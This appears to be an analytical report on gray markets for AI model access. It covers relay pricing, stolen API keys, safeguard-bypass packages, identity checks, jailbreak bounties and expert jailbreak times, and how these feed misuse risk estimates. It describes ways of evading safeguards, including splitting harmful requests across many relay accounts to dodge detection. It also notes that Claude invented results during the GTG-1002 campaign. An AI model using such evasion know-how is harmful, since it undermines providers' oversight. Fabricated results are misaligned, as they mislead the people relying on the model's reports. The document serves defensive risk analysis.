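The service Poison Claude charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token, depending on the model. Okta took this range from the service's website, where the seller explains that the accounts come from Amazon's free credits. Okta also found a page that the operators had accidentally left exposed, which showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Few other offers have a customer count that the seller didn't intend to advertise.

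Qian reports that Chinese relays usually charge 1 yuan for each dollar's worth of tokens, or about 14% of the official price at 7 yuan to the dollar. She puts the usual discount at 70% to 90% and says prices can fall to 5% of the official price. Her evidence comes from public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, so it describes what customers commonly see rather than a measured average.

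The largest discount appeared on a relay operator's price-comparison site, which listed $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, by skybrian, reproduces parts of an article about it that Matt Lenhard published on the website Vectoral. The article describes the price as "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which would be worse than paying full price. The 0.13 is the price in yuan of each dollar of credit (425 divided by 3,333). At 7 yuan to the dollar, the package costs about $61, or 1.8 cents per dollar of credit. A dollar therefore buys about $55 of usage, more than 400 times the article's figure.

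That is a discount of 98%, slightly more than the 97% maximum that Google's researchers reported. Lenhard relied mainly on a thread in a Chinese-language forum, according to Willison, and the 425 yuan is an asking price. But the market is large. The ten busiest relays Lenhard tracks receive a combined 3.6 million visits a month, although many visitors presumably never buy anything.

| Offer | Share of official price | Where the access comes from | Basis for the price |
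|---|---|---|---|
| Package on a Chinese price-comparison site | About 2% | Unknown | A listing that Lenhard reported |
| Poison Claude | 5% to 15% | Cloud accounts with free credit | The seller's website, which Okta examined |
| Chinese relays in general | 10% to 30%, sometimes 5% | Free credit, shared subscriptions, discounts, stolen cards | Public discussions and conversations, from Qian |
| silver.inc | 40% to 60% | Open servers and other unauthorised access | The marketplace's discounts, as Cohen and Fogel report them |

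A customer may pay much more than the advertised share. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to official APIs and to 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Five of the relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official API did. They could check account balances at six services, including one of those five. That relay had charged for the extra tokens. They can't tell whether the relays added text to the requests or just inflated the count.

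Suppose a relay charges 10% of the official price and a customer sends a request of 3,000 tokens. With 4,200 extra tokens, the customer pays for 7,200, which costs 24% of the official price for the original request. With 60,000 extra, the input costs 2.1 times the official price. Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave answers that differed from the official model's, compared with two of the other ten, though a gap that size could be chance (p = 0.07). The sample left out relays that take only cryptocurrency or have no English interface, including services like Poison Claude and much of the Chinese market.

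### What the discount depends on

A discount built on free credit puts a limit on what an account can cost the seller. Suppose each account comes with C dollars of credit, and the relay charges customers a fraction d of the official price. The account brings in at most d × C. If a is what the relay pays for the account, a seller who breaks even must have

a ≤ d × C

Poison Claude charges 5% to 15% of the official rate, so an account with $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15 and can cost the operators at most that much. If they also collect Amazon's second $100, the limit is $10 to $30. Qian reports that new Anthropic API accounts come with $5 of credit, which brings in 50 cents at 10% of the official price. A verification code for a US phone number costs an average of 26 cents, which would leave about 24 cents for everything else. These discounts are possible only because accounts are cheap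 to open.

The bound doesn't apply to shared subscriptions, because their discount comes from the provider's own pricing. According to the personal blog gogoduck912, a $200 Claude Max subscription is worth thousands of dollars at API prices. If it is worth $2,000, a reseller can pay Anthropic in full, charge 10% of the API price and break even. The blog describes how this kind of business once collapsed within a week, after a provider closed the gap between the two prices. A similar change could raise relay prices several-fold even if no safeguard changed.

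Stolen access costs the seller least, yet silver.inc, which sells it, offers the smallest discount in the table. Its customers may have no cheaper seller they trust, or may not know about the Chinese relays. Its price probably depends more on what customers will pay than on what the access costs to steal.

Like wrapper services, relays may sell below cost if they can make money from their customers' data. Records of programmers working with Claude are useful for training other models. If a request costs a relay 3 cents and the record of it sells for 1 cent, the relay breaks even by charging 2 cents. Several Chinese developers have said that relays use cheap tokens to attract customers and make their profit from the data. Qian found datasets of Claude's reasoning online with no clear source, but she couldn't verify that relays systematically sell such records. Okta describes the same practice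 but cites ChinaTalk, the publication Qian wrote for, so the two accounts are not independent.

An analyst who takes 10% of the official price as the cost of access may therefore underestimate the circumvention cost for a customer with secrets to protect, because that figure leaves out the risk of trusting the relay's operator. Someone planning a crime reveals the plan to the operator, who could sell it or use it for blackmail.

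### The victim's bill

The owner of a stolen account can lose far more than any customer pays. Okta reports that in April 2026 a software architect received a bill for $25,000 of AI use he had not authorised, and an organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. When Sysdig, a cloud security company, first described such attacks in May 2024, it estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, with thieves using the model as much as the account's limits allowed.

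At 10% of the official price, a relay's customers would have paid $2,500 for the architect's $25,000 of usage. The thief may have spent only a few dollars on the key. Of these three figures, only the $2,500 measures what users paid for access. It is a total across many customers and a very large number of requests, since $25,000 pays for about four million messages at the 0.6 cents per message estimated for Grok 4.3.

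The bill depends mostly on how long the theft goes unnoticed and whether the account has a spending limit. Willison wants providers to offer strict limits that cut off a key as soon as it reaches a set amount. Suppose a thief pays $5 for each key. One key without a limit could supply the whole $25,000, but if each key had a $100 limit, the thief would need 250 keys. Those would cost $1,250, or 5 cents for each dollar of usage. The thief could still sell at 10% of the official price and make a profit, so a spending limit would do more to protect the victim than to keep buyers out.

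In *LLMjacking*, published by Sysdig, Morin (2026) argues that the trade in stolen access lets people with no technical skill buy what they once had to steal. Buying access spares them the theft, but it doesn't get them past a model's refusals.

### The access cost of a harmful project

Most of these prices are per token, but someone who breaks the rules mainly uses up accounts. Suppose a harmful project needs M requests, the provider bans an account after h of them, and a new account costs a. The project uses up M/h accounts, so its access cost is

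(M/h) × a

As a hypothetical example, if a project takes 500 requests and each $20 account provides 50, the project needs ten accounts and access costs $200.

M counts every request, including the ones that fail. If the model refuses half of them, a project that needs 500 answers has to make 1,000 requests, and access costs $400. If each account also takes half an hour of work at $50 an hour, the ten accounts in the first example cost another $250 in labor, which is more than the price of the accounts themselves. The formula assumes that each ban comes after exactly 50 requests. If each request instead carries a one-in-50 chance of a ban, the attacker needs about 11 accounts on average, the first one and roughly ten replacements.

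Of the three numbers, h is the least certain. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that Anthropic detected more than 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to three Chinese AI companies, or about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, 500 requests would fit on a single account and access would cost $20 instead of $200. But the companies wanted answers to train their own models on, and few of those requests would have looked dangerous individually. Requests for malware would probably lead to a ban much sooner. Outsiders mostly have to guess h, which providers can work out from their records.

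If the provider starts banning misusers twice as quickly, h falls from 50 to 25 and access costs $400. The advertised price of a relay would hardly change, because most of its customers are programmers and students looking for a discount. To see why, let s be the share of a relay's requests that are harmful, and H the number of ordinary requests an account survives. The relay's average spending on accounts per request is

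a × [(1 − s)/H + s/h]

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, an account lasts for 5,000 ordinary requests, and accounts again cost $20. The relay spends 0.44 cents per request on accounts when h is 50 and 0.48 cents when h is 25. Halving h makes the defence against misuse twice as strong but raises the relay's account costs by only 9%, so an analyst watching its prices would probably miss the change.

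By the same arithmetic, a relay can subsidise misuse. The customer making 500 harmful requests gets ten accounts banned, which costs the relay $200, but pays only for tokens and an average share of the account costs, about $2.20. The relay's operator can see the requests and may drop the customer after noticing them, but until then the ordinary customers pay for most of the bans.

Relays can also make h larger. If a relay spreads the 500 requests over 100 accounts, each account sends only five, so a provider that bans an account at its fiftieth harmful request would ban none of them. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many accounts and conversations, and it has caught a network of automated accounts producing spam. Qian argues that such patterns are much harder to see when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and sends them through different accounts.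 The provider also sees the relay's internet address instead of the customer's. An analyst should therefore estimate h separately for people who buy their own accounts and for people who use a relay.

### Access and filter evasion sold together

The formula leaves out the cost of getting past refusals and filters, which a buyer may pay to the same seller. Microsoft sued one such seller, a group it calls Storm-2139, in December 2024 and named four alleged members in February 2025. Microsoft said the group's members had used customers' stolen credentials to get into AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service, and had altered what the services could do. It said they then resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

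The price of such a package covers both the account and the bypass. To separate the two, an analyst needs more information, and the most useful would be the same seller's price for plain access. If a group charged $20 a month for a stolen account and $50 for one with a way past the filters, customers would be paying $30 for the bypass. That $30 would have all the same problems as a wrapper service's price.

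If the package is the only thing on sale, its price is still the most a customer has to spend to get the images. But the price doesn't show which safeguard to strengthen. Stricter filters would make the bypass more expensive, and better protection of customers' keys would make the accounts more expensive, but either could raise the package's price by the same amount. A lawsuit may provide information that advertisements don't, because a court can order the disclosure of payment records and customer lists.

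### Identity checks as a before-and-after test

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie. Any later rise in the price of Claude accounts might show how much the check adds to the cost of access. The prices that Qian and Okta published can't show this, because both were collecting them after the checks began and neither gives a matching price from before.

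A proper test needs dated prices for the same kind of account from the same sellers, over several months on either side of April. It also needs prices for accounts with a provider that added no such check, because demand for AI was rising generally. If a Claude account went from $20 to $32 while a comparable account elsewhere went from $20 to $24, the analyst would attribute about $8 of the increase to the check. A daily index like COTSI, which covers phone verification, would suit this test well.

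Even good price data might not show the effect, because Anthropic checks only some users. Suppose a new account costs a seller $20 and Anthropic challenges one in ten. The seller could pay for a real person's identity each time. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks, and that in an earlier black market for accounts with the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. At $30 for each challenged account, the average cost per account rises to $23. If the seller instead discards the challenged accounts and sells the other nine, the cost rises to only $22.22. Discarding is cheaper as long as Anthropic challenges fewer than a third of new accounts.

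The analyst therefore needs to know what share of accounts Anthropic challenges, and only Anthropic can provide that figure. The price of accounts that have already passed the check would be more informative than the average price. The number of accounts on sale would be too, since sellers may run out before they raise prices. In the first weeks, they might also be selling accounts they opened before the check existed, at the old price.

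Sellers can avoid the check by getting Claude from somewhere else. Poison Claude was still selling cheap access in July 2026 through Amazon's cloud, where Anthropic's check on its own users presumably doesn't apply. Lenhard suspects that abuse will move towards other companies' products, such as customer-service chatbots that relays can use to get free answers. If Claude accounts became expensive but relay prices stayed low, the check would have closed one route without much changing the overall cost of access.

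Misusers might still be worse off. A relay can switch all its customers to Amazon accounts or chatbots at once, but a misuser who avoids relays for fear of exposure has to pay for a verified account. If the check adds $30 to the price of a $20 account, the ten accounts in the earlier example cost $500 instead of $200. The test should therefore track account prices and relay prices separately.

### Models for vetted organisations only

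Control over access matters most when a model is too dangerous to offer to the public. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and biology research, which is available only to organisations that have passed a verification programme. Getting an account may be the hardest part of misusing such a model, so a confirmed price for an account would be unusually useful.

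Nobody seems to have published one, and the forum threads that Hudson Rock found don't include one. Someone is also rumoured to have resold access to an unreleased Anthropic model called Claude Oceanus. VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* found no public evidence that the model existed as a product, and no statement from Anthropic confirming the resale.

The best-documented case of unauthorised access may have involved no sale. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, members of a private Discord group got into the model with the help of a contractor's credentials. They used it for about two weeks, according to *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the intruders had reached its own systems.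 Access may have cost almost nothing for people with the right connections, even though a stranger might not have been able to buy it for $30,000.

An expert told Fortune (2026) that although Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, thousands of their employees probably had access, and he considered a leak almost inevitable. Even if each of 3,000 people had only a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. To bring it down to 5%, the risk per person would have to be about one in 60,000. Anthropic later planned to expand the programme to around 200 organisations, which would make 5% even harder to achieve.

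If such access did come up for sale, its price would depend on how likely the employee selling it thought they were to be caught and how badly they needed the money, so one sale would be a poor guide to the price of the next. The price of a pooled Claude account measures something different, because a relay operator who loses an account buys another, while an employee who sells a login risks a career and possibly prison, and can probably do it only once.

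Verifying an offer would also be difficult. An investigator can usually compare a reseller's answers with those of the official model, but only vetted organisations can query the official version of Mythos, so the investigator would need help from one of them or from Anthropic. Customers who have never used Mythos are unlikely to notice if a fraudster sells them a weaker model under its name, and detection is even less likely with a model like Oceanus, which has no public reference. Anyone with a genuine login has good reason to use it quietly or sell it to someone they know, so the lack of verified listings doesn't show that access is expensive. An analyst should record that there is no verified price and treat the cost as unknown.

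## What the prices say about capable attackers

The visible market mostly serves fraud, phishing and ordinary malware. In early 2026, Sophos' *AI in the underground* found forum advertisements for voice bots that make scam calls, fake online personas for romance fraud, and Apex AI, a tool for card fraud and malware. Sophos did not check whether any of these products worked.

There seems to be no verified offer of help with biological or chemical weapons, and so no price for it. Neither Sophos nor ZeroFox describes any such offer, though both were studying cybercrime and a dedicated search might find one. The investigators who tested Luciferus and the newer WormGPT services asked for malware and phishing material.

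An analyst shouldn't assume that a jailbreak sold for malware will also work on biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its safeguards on other harmful subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, attributes the gap to AI companies' extra work on a narrow set of requests.

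Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the closest thing to a sale of biological help. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform with dozens of life-science users in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. Many of them were virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. The platform's developers later routed biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, but Claude did help edit some of the project's later results.

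Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm, and it gives no prices. The platform's fee would in any case mainly reflect the cost of reaching Claude from a blocked country and the convenience of an automatic substitute, rather than the cost of defeating Anthropic's biology filter.

### Why skilled groups may stay out of the market

A group with its own experts may have no reason to buy. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, ten minutes of work on a weakly protected subject costs $17. Subscribing to Kriminal's $34.99 tier would cost $235 if the same expert spent two hours arranging and checking the purchase.

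That comparison depends on the model. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $600, so an expert might prefer to buy a bypass for GPT-5.5 if a seller had an equally effective one.

A group that finds a bypass also loses something by selling it, because the provider may buy a copy and close the hole. Let W be what the bypass is worth to the group each week, K the number of weeks it would last if kept secret, and S the number it would last once on sale. Selling pays only if the revenue R satisfies

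R > W × (K − S)

Suppose a bypass is worth $5,000 a week to an extortion group and would last 20 weeks if kept secret but only four if sold publicly. Selling it would give up 16 weeks of use, so the group would need more than $80,000 from sales to come out ahead. At 10 cents a message, Kriminal's claimed message count implies revenue of about $1,840. With the same lifetimes, someone expecting that much would sell only if private use were worth less than $115 a week. Public sellers therefore tend to be people who have little use for their own bypasses or who expect the provider to block those bypasses soon anyway.

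Buyers with secrets also have to worry about relays that sell records of their requests. Qian couldn't verify that relays do this systematically, but Anthropic says that AI companies buy such records to train models. It also accuses Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had submitted camera surveillance data about a single person, thinking that a Chinese model was processing it. The case shows how easily an intermediary can expose a secret, but also that people with secrets don't always avoid convenient commercial services.

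Private deals hide still more prices. Sophos has seen more offers since January 2026 to hire or partner with people who can put AI to use for others, including advertisements for prompt engineers, but it quotes no wages. Wage data would be a better guide than subscription prices to what it costs a group to make its own bypass, since such a group pays mainly for skilled time. Sophos also notes that some criminals may be experimenting without posting on forums at all.

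### How the groups in threat reports got access

The best-known case of a capable group misusing a commercial model involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

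GTG-1002 built its own software to direct many copies of Claude and invented its own cover story to get past Claude's refusals. The software was built mostly around ordinary open-source security tools. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the next ten days as it found them. Anthropic doesn't say how the group got the accounts.

No subscription described so far would have suited this operation. The group sustained several operations per second at its peak. Even at two requests a second, it would have used up the 1,800 monthly messages in Kriminal's largest tier in 15 minutes. At that rate, it would have paid $720 an hour at Kriminal's price of 10 cents a message.

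The group's own spending would also be hard to convert into a circumvention cost. Suppose the software took 1,000 hours to build. Most of that time probably went into automating the attack, which the group would have wanted even if Claude never refused anything. Only the extra hours caused by the safeguards would count. The group also had to check Claude's work, because Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, but that expense came from the model's limits rather than its safeguards.

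Anthropic's 2026 report says more about access. The table adds seven of its cases to GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group".

| Group | Activity | How it reached Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state espionage | Not stated |
| GTG-20006 | Russian state espionage | Not stated |
| GTG-50014 | Data theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | Keys stolen from victims, one of which lasted about three weeks |
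| GTG-50020 | Extortion, then attacks on AI companies | Keys stolen from a victim |
| GTG-50029 | One activist attacking European political parties and media | Stolen keys, for a month |
| GTG-27005 | Russian freelancers developing an armed drone swarm | Their own accounts, through rented servers that hid their location |
| GTG-15001 | A network of deceptive dating apps | Chinese resellers and proxies |
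| Virology platform | Research support, including work on dangerous viruses | Resellers and accounts under false identities |

Three of the eight stole their access and two used resellers. GTG-50020 switched to its victim's keys as soon as it had them, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. An analyst could not have used the retail price of an ordinary Claude account to estimate what that model was worth to the group or how much more it would have cost to reach.

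These are cases Anthropic caught and chose to publish, and it says they are notable examples rather than typical misuse. A group that succeeded unnoticed would appear in neither the report nor the market. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it accuses, and its call for restricted access to advanced biology models matches how it sells its own. As with the security companies, Anthropic's less flattering statements about itself deserve more weight. One is its admission that its safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests from a group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets.

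The reports also make it harder to decide who counts as capable. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones more in how they organise AI systems than in technical skill. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a criminal with basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. An analyst who uses retail prices for amateurs and a separate estimate for professionals may put such people in the wrong group.

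### Why the retail price can be too high or too low

A capable group can probably get help with ordinary cybercrime for less than the retail price. Its members can find weak safeguards quickly, steal keys during attacks they were carrying out anyway, and spread the cost over many victims. They may also be able to avoid commercial safeguards altogether by running an open model, if they can accept being several months behind the leading closed models. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

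The retail price is probably far below the cost of getting well-protected help over a long period. Suppose a group needs biological help from a commercial model for six months, the provider closes each bypass after a week, and an expert takes five hours to find the next. The group needs 26 bypasses, which take 130 hours and cost $13,000 at $100 an hour. A $100 monthly subscription to a general criminal chatbot would cost $600 over the same period, but the group would have no reason to expect the chatbot to answer its biological questions.

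Reliable access costs more. If a bypass has an 80% chance of working on any given day, a customer who wants help with phishing can wait a day when it fails. A group that needs help on 99% of days would want three bypasses, because the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. Maintaining three would cost $39,000 over the six months. The 0.8% figure assumes that the bypasses fail independently, which is optimistic because a single filter update could close them all.

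The risk of being exposed by a seller can cost a capable group more than the seller's subscription. If an operation is worth $2 million to the group and the seller has a 1% chance of exposing it, the expected loss is $20,000. The group would be willing to spend up to about that much on a private bypass, even if the subscription cost only $20.

Harmful help from the best-protected models may not be for sale on forums at any price. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a filter that blocks requests for harmful or dual-use biology help and passes them to a less capable model. Anthropic also expects to block high-risk cyber work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts. In June 2026, ZeroFox found Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Stronger safeguards could explain the difference, but Fable 5 had been out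 for only a week when ZeroFox finished its report, and the US export controls were already in force.

One of Anthropic's biology cases shows how low spending can hide this kind of cost. A researcher outside the US spent weeks planning experiments on how highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Reaching Claude from an unsupported region took only a rented server and an anonymous email account. But the filters on stronger models kept the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help. The researcher's spending therefore measures the cost of that help, not the cost of getting expert assistance from Opus 5.

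In these examples, a capable group would spend less than the retail price on malware but more than 20 times the retail price on biology, so an analyst can't use a single multiplier to adjust retail prices for an attacker's skill.

### Shared suppliers and techniques that spread

Retail prices could still indicate what capable groups pay if those groups depend on the same suppliers as ordinary criminals. There is good evidence that many do. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts carrying Alibaba's requests to Claude also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another relay had more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a full grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. If a large organisation buys from the same pool of accounts as everyone else, it should also pay more when the pool's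 costs rise.

Capable groups also buy standard services. GTG-50020 had the skill to break into AI companies, but it used commercial CAPTCHA-solving services to open fraudulent accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, evidently seeing no need to solve the CAPTCHAs itself.

Market prices can show what stolen access is worth even to a group that steals its own and never buys any, because it could sell that access instead. If a broker would pay $50 for a stolen key, a thief who uses up the key loses $50 in sales.

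Techniques also spread. In November 2025, Anthropic reported methods that let a group, GTG-1002, automate most of an attack. Anthropic says these methods have since reached every class of attacker it investigated. Free software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build. If bypasses spread in a similar way, their retail price may reflect what a capable group paid earlier.

These arguments are much stronger for access than for refusals, because the shared suppliers mostly sell accounts and keys, and the free software automates attacks. A bypass may also never get a retail price, because the provider can close it before it reaches the forums. If it would have taken six months to get there and the provider closes it after four, a capable group could still have used it for those four months.

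Shared suppliers can also give different customers different goods. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. A group that can test what it receives would soon switch suppliers, while less careful customers might keep paying.

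The orthopoxvirus application is the best case for using a retail price to estimate circumvention cost. Anthropic says its filters didn't block the work because the proposal was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus. The customer needed only access to Opus 5, so the relay's price would have been the entire monetary cost of circumvention. The same is true of any harmful work outside a filter's scope, however skilled the person doing it. An analyst needs to know what the filter is meant to block before deciding whether the price of access is enough for the estimate.

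### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

Developers sometimes offer to buy bypasses that nobody sells openly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward at $25,000 in April but required only five answers, all on biology. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and made the programme permanent. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July.

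OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won or why it raised the reward. The company may have found that $25,000 attracted too little effort, or may value a successful report more as its models improve. The rewards are also for different tasks. Finding one prompt that works on ten questions is presumably harder than finding one that works on five, so the cost of defeating the safeguards can change even when the reward doesn't.

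In an early test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters aimed at questions about dangerous weapons, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to test a later version that refused fewer harmless requests. About 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer questions about chemical weapons. Four got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

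That comes to about $15 for each hour that participants spent, but that isn't the price of jailbreaking labor. Most participants earned nothing, and many probably took part out of curiosity or for recognition. Some people publish jailbreaks without any prize. For instance, an AI hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, though SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic says it wasn't a real jailbreak. Someone who wants publicity may give away a bypass that took weeks to find.

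OpenAI's rules exclude most of the people whose costs an analyst wants to know. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a confidentiality agreement, so few extortionists or state hackers will apply. The agreement also stops participants from publishing their findings, so they give up some of the recognition a public jailbreak would bring, although an invitation from OpenAI may help their careers.

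The task also differs from an attacker's. OpenAI wants one prompt that answers all five questions without triggering moderation. An attacker might accept several prompts, a few bans and answers to only two of the questions, but may also need weeks of accurate help rather than five answers. The reward, like an exploit broker's price, also reflects what the finding is worth to the buyer.

A simple bound puts numbers on Ozment's warning that a reward may go unclaimed because few people have tried. Suppose a single prize of R dollars goes to the first success, and participants value their time at w dollars an hour. Their chances of winning add up to at most one. If they work only as long as the money they expect to win covers their time, their total effort can't exceed

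R/w

If participants value their time at $50 an hour, a $25,000 prize justifies at most 500 hours of work among all of them, and a $50,000 prize justifies 1,000. If 50 equally skilled people compete for the smaller prize, each has at most a 2% chance of winning, so none should spend more than ten hours on it. An outsider who sees the prize go unclaimed can't tell whether the safeguard resisted 500 hours of expert work or most applicants gave up after an afternoon.

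Anthropic's participants put in far more time than this formula predicts. At $50 an hour, $15,000 would justify only 300 hours, a tenth of what they spent. This is another sign that money wasn't their only motive. So when a company cites an unclaimed prize, analysts should ask who tried to win it and how many hours they worked.

### Expert hours

AISI directly reports how long specialists take to defeat safeguards. These specialists have been attacking models for years, often in cooperation with the developers, so their times are a better guide to the effort a capable group would need than a subscription price is.

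| Safeguards tested | Expert time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart, biological misuse | About 10 minutes | Broken with a known public attack |
| Later of the two models, biological misuse | More than 7 hours | Broken |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours | Broken |
| The same model, other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes | Broken |
| GPT-5.5, malicious cyber requests | 6 hours | Broken; AISI could not verify OpenAI's final repairs |

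The 40-fold increase in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes from the first two rows. The increase is real progress for the defenders, but the two times measure different work. On the earlier model, AISI used an attack it already knew about, so the ten minutes leave out whatever time somebody else had spent finding it. The seven hours were spent attacking a model on which the easy attacks had presumably failed. In the terms used for jailbreak sellers, the first figure is closer to a marginal cost and the second to a fixed cost.

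Capable models don't necessarily have strong safeguards. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to deliberate investment. He also found that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. An analyst therefore can't apply the figure for one company's model to a rival's model of similar ability.

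At $100 an hour, seven hours of AISI's time would cost $700, about a seventieth of OpenAI's $50,000 reward. If the reward were a market price, experts like AISI's would be turning down more than $7,000 an hour. But AISI's test and OpenAI's contest involve different models and rules, and very few people are as experienced as AISI's experts. In Anthropic's public test, participants spent about 925 hours for each person who got through every level. Comparing that figure with AISI's seven hours is rough for the same reasons, but an analyst who assumed that a novice would need seven hours, or that a state group would need 925, could be wrong by a factor of 100.

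The hours AISI's researchers spent leave out some of the work and expense a capable group would face. The researchers presumably don't have to replace banned accounts, hide who they are or keep a bypass working for months. A state agency with a similar team might find a bypass as quickly, but it would still have to do all three. AISI's researchers also have tools and knowledge from two years of earlier tests, which a new group would have to build or buy.

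Expert time may also become a worse measure of how hard safeguards are to defeat as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A group with a similar technique might need fewer expert hours for each new bypass but more money for computing and accounts. The five- and seven-hour figures are for models from 2025, and AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for biological safeguards as of late October 2026. An analyst assessing GPT-5.6 or Opus 5 should ask the developer for a test of that model that reports expert hours, computing costs and the number of accounts separately.

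## Putting price evidence into a risk estimate

A safeguard that is difficult or expensive to circumvent can reduce misuse in three ways. It discourages some people from trying, uses up time that others would have spent on the attack itself, and delays the attacks that still succeed. A price belongs in a risk estimate only if the analyst can use it to learn about one of these effects.

### Cost in the example safety case

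Clymer and colleagues concentrate on lost time. Their experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from each success (D), the chance p(t) that an attempt succeeds after t days of work, and the distribution f(t) of how long attackers are willing to work. The expected annual damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Safeguards lower it by increasing the time attackers need to reach a given chance of success. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model makes ten requests a day and has a 5% chance of success after 20 days. If getting those 200 requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same 5%.

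The table applies this to an invented group of attackers who, when the safeguards work, spend half their time evading them.

| Days the attacker will work | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI, safeguards working | Success with AI, safeguards defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 60 | 30% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 120 | 10% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | | 1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

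With 40 attempts a year, the AI adds 0.16 successful attacks if the safeguards work and 1.08 if they don't.

A novice who buys a working jailbreak moves from the fourth column to the fifth. The model includes only time, so an analyst has to convert the price into hours. At $50 an hour, a $100 jailbreak is equivalent to two hours of work and a $500 one to ten, and either is trivial compared with the weeks of searching it replaces. The price starts to matter only as it approaches the novice's $30,000 budget. For this model, knowing whether an offer works matters much more than knowing whether it costs $100 or $500.

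Clymer and colleagues measure the effort of circumvention in red-team hours and do not use market prices. They also hold the number of attempts fixed, even when they simulate a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available. A cheap, well-advertised service might attract people who would never have tried otherwise. If it raised attempts from 40 to 60, there would be 2.22 successes a year with the safeguards defeated, compared with 0.4 without the AI. The AI would then add 1.82 successes a year, rather than the 1.08 it would add with 40 attempts.

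The printed equation for risk without an AI assistant needs correcting before use because it contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, the equation implies that the AI in the table lowers the average chance of success by 2.3 percentage points, when the AI actually raises it by 0.4.

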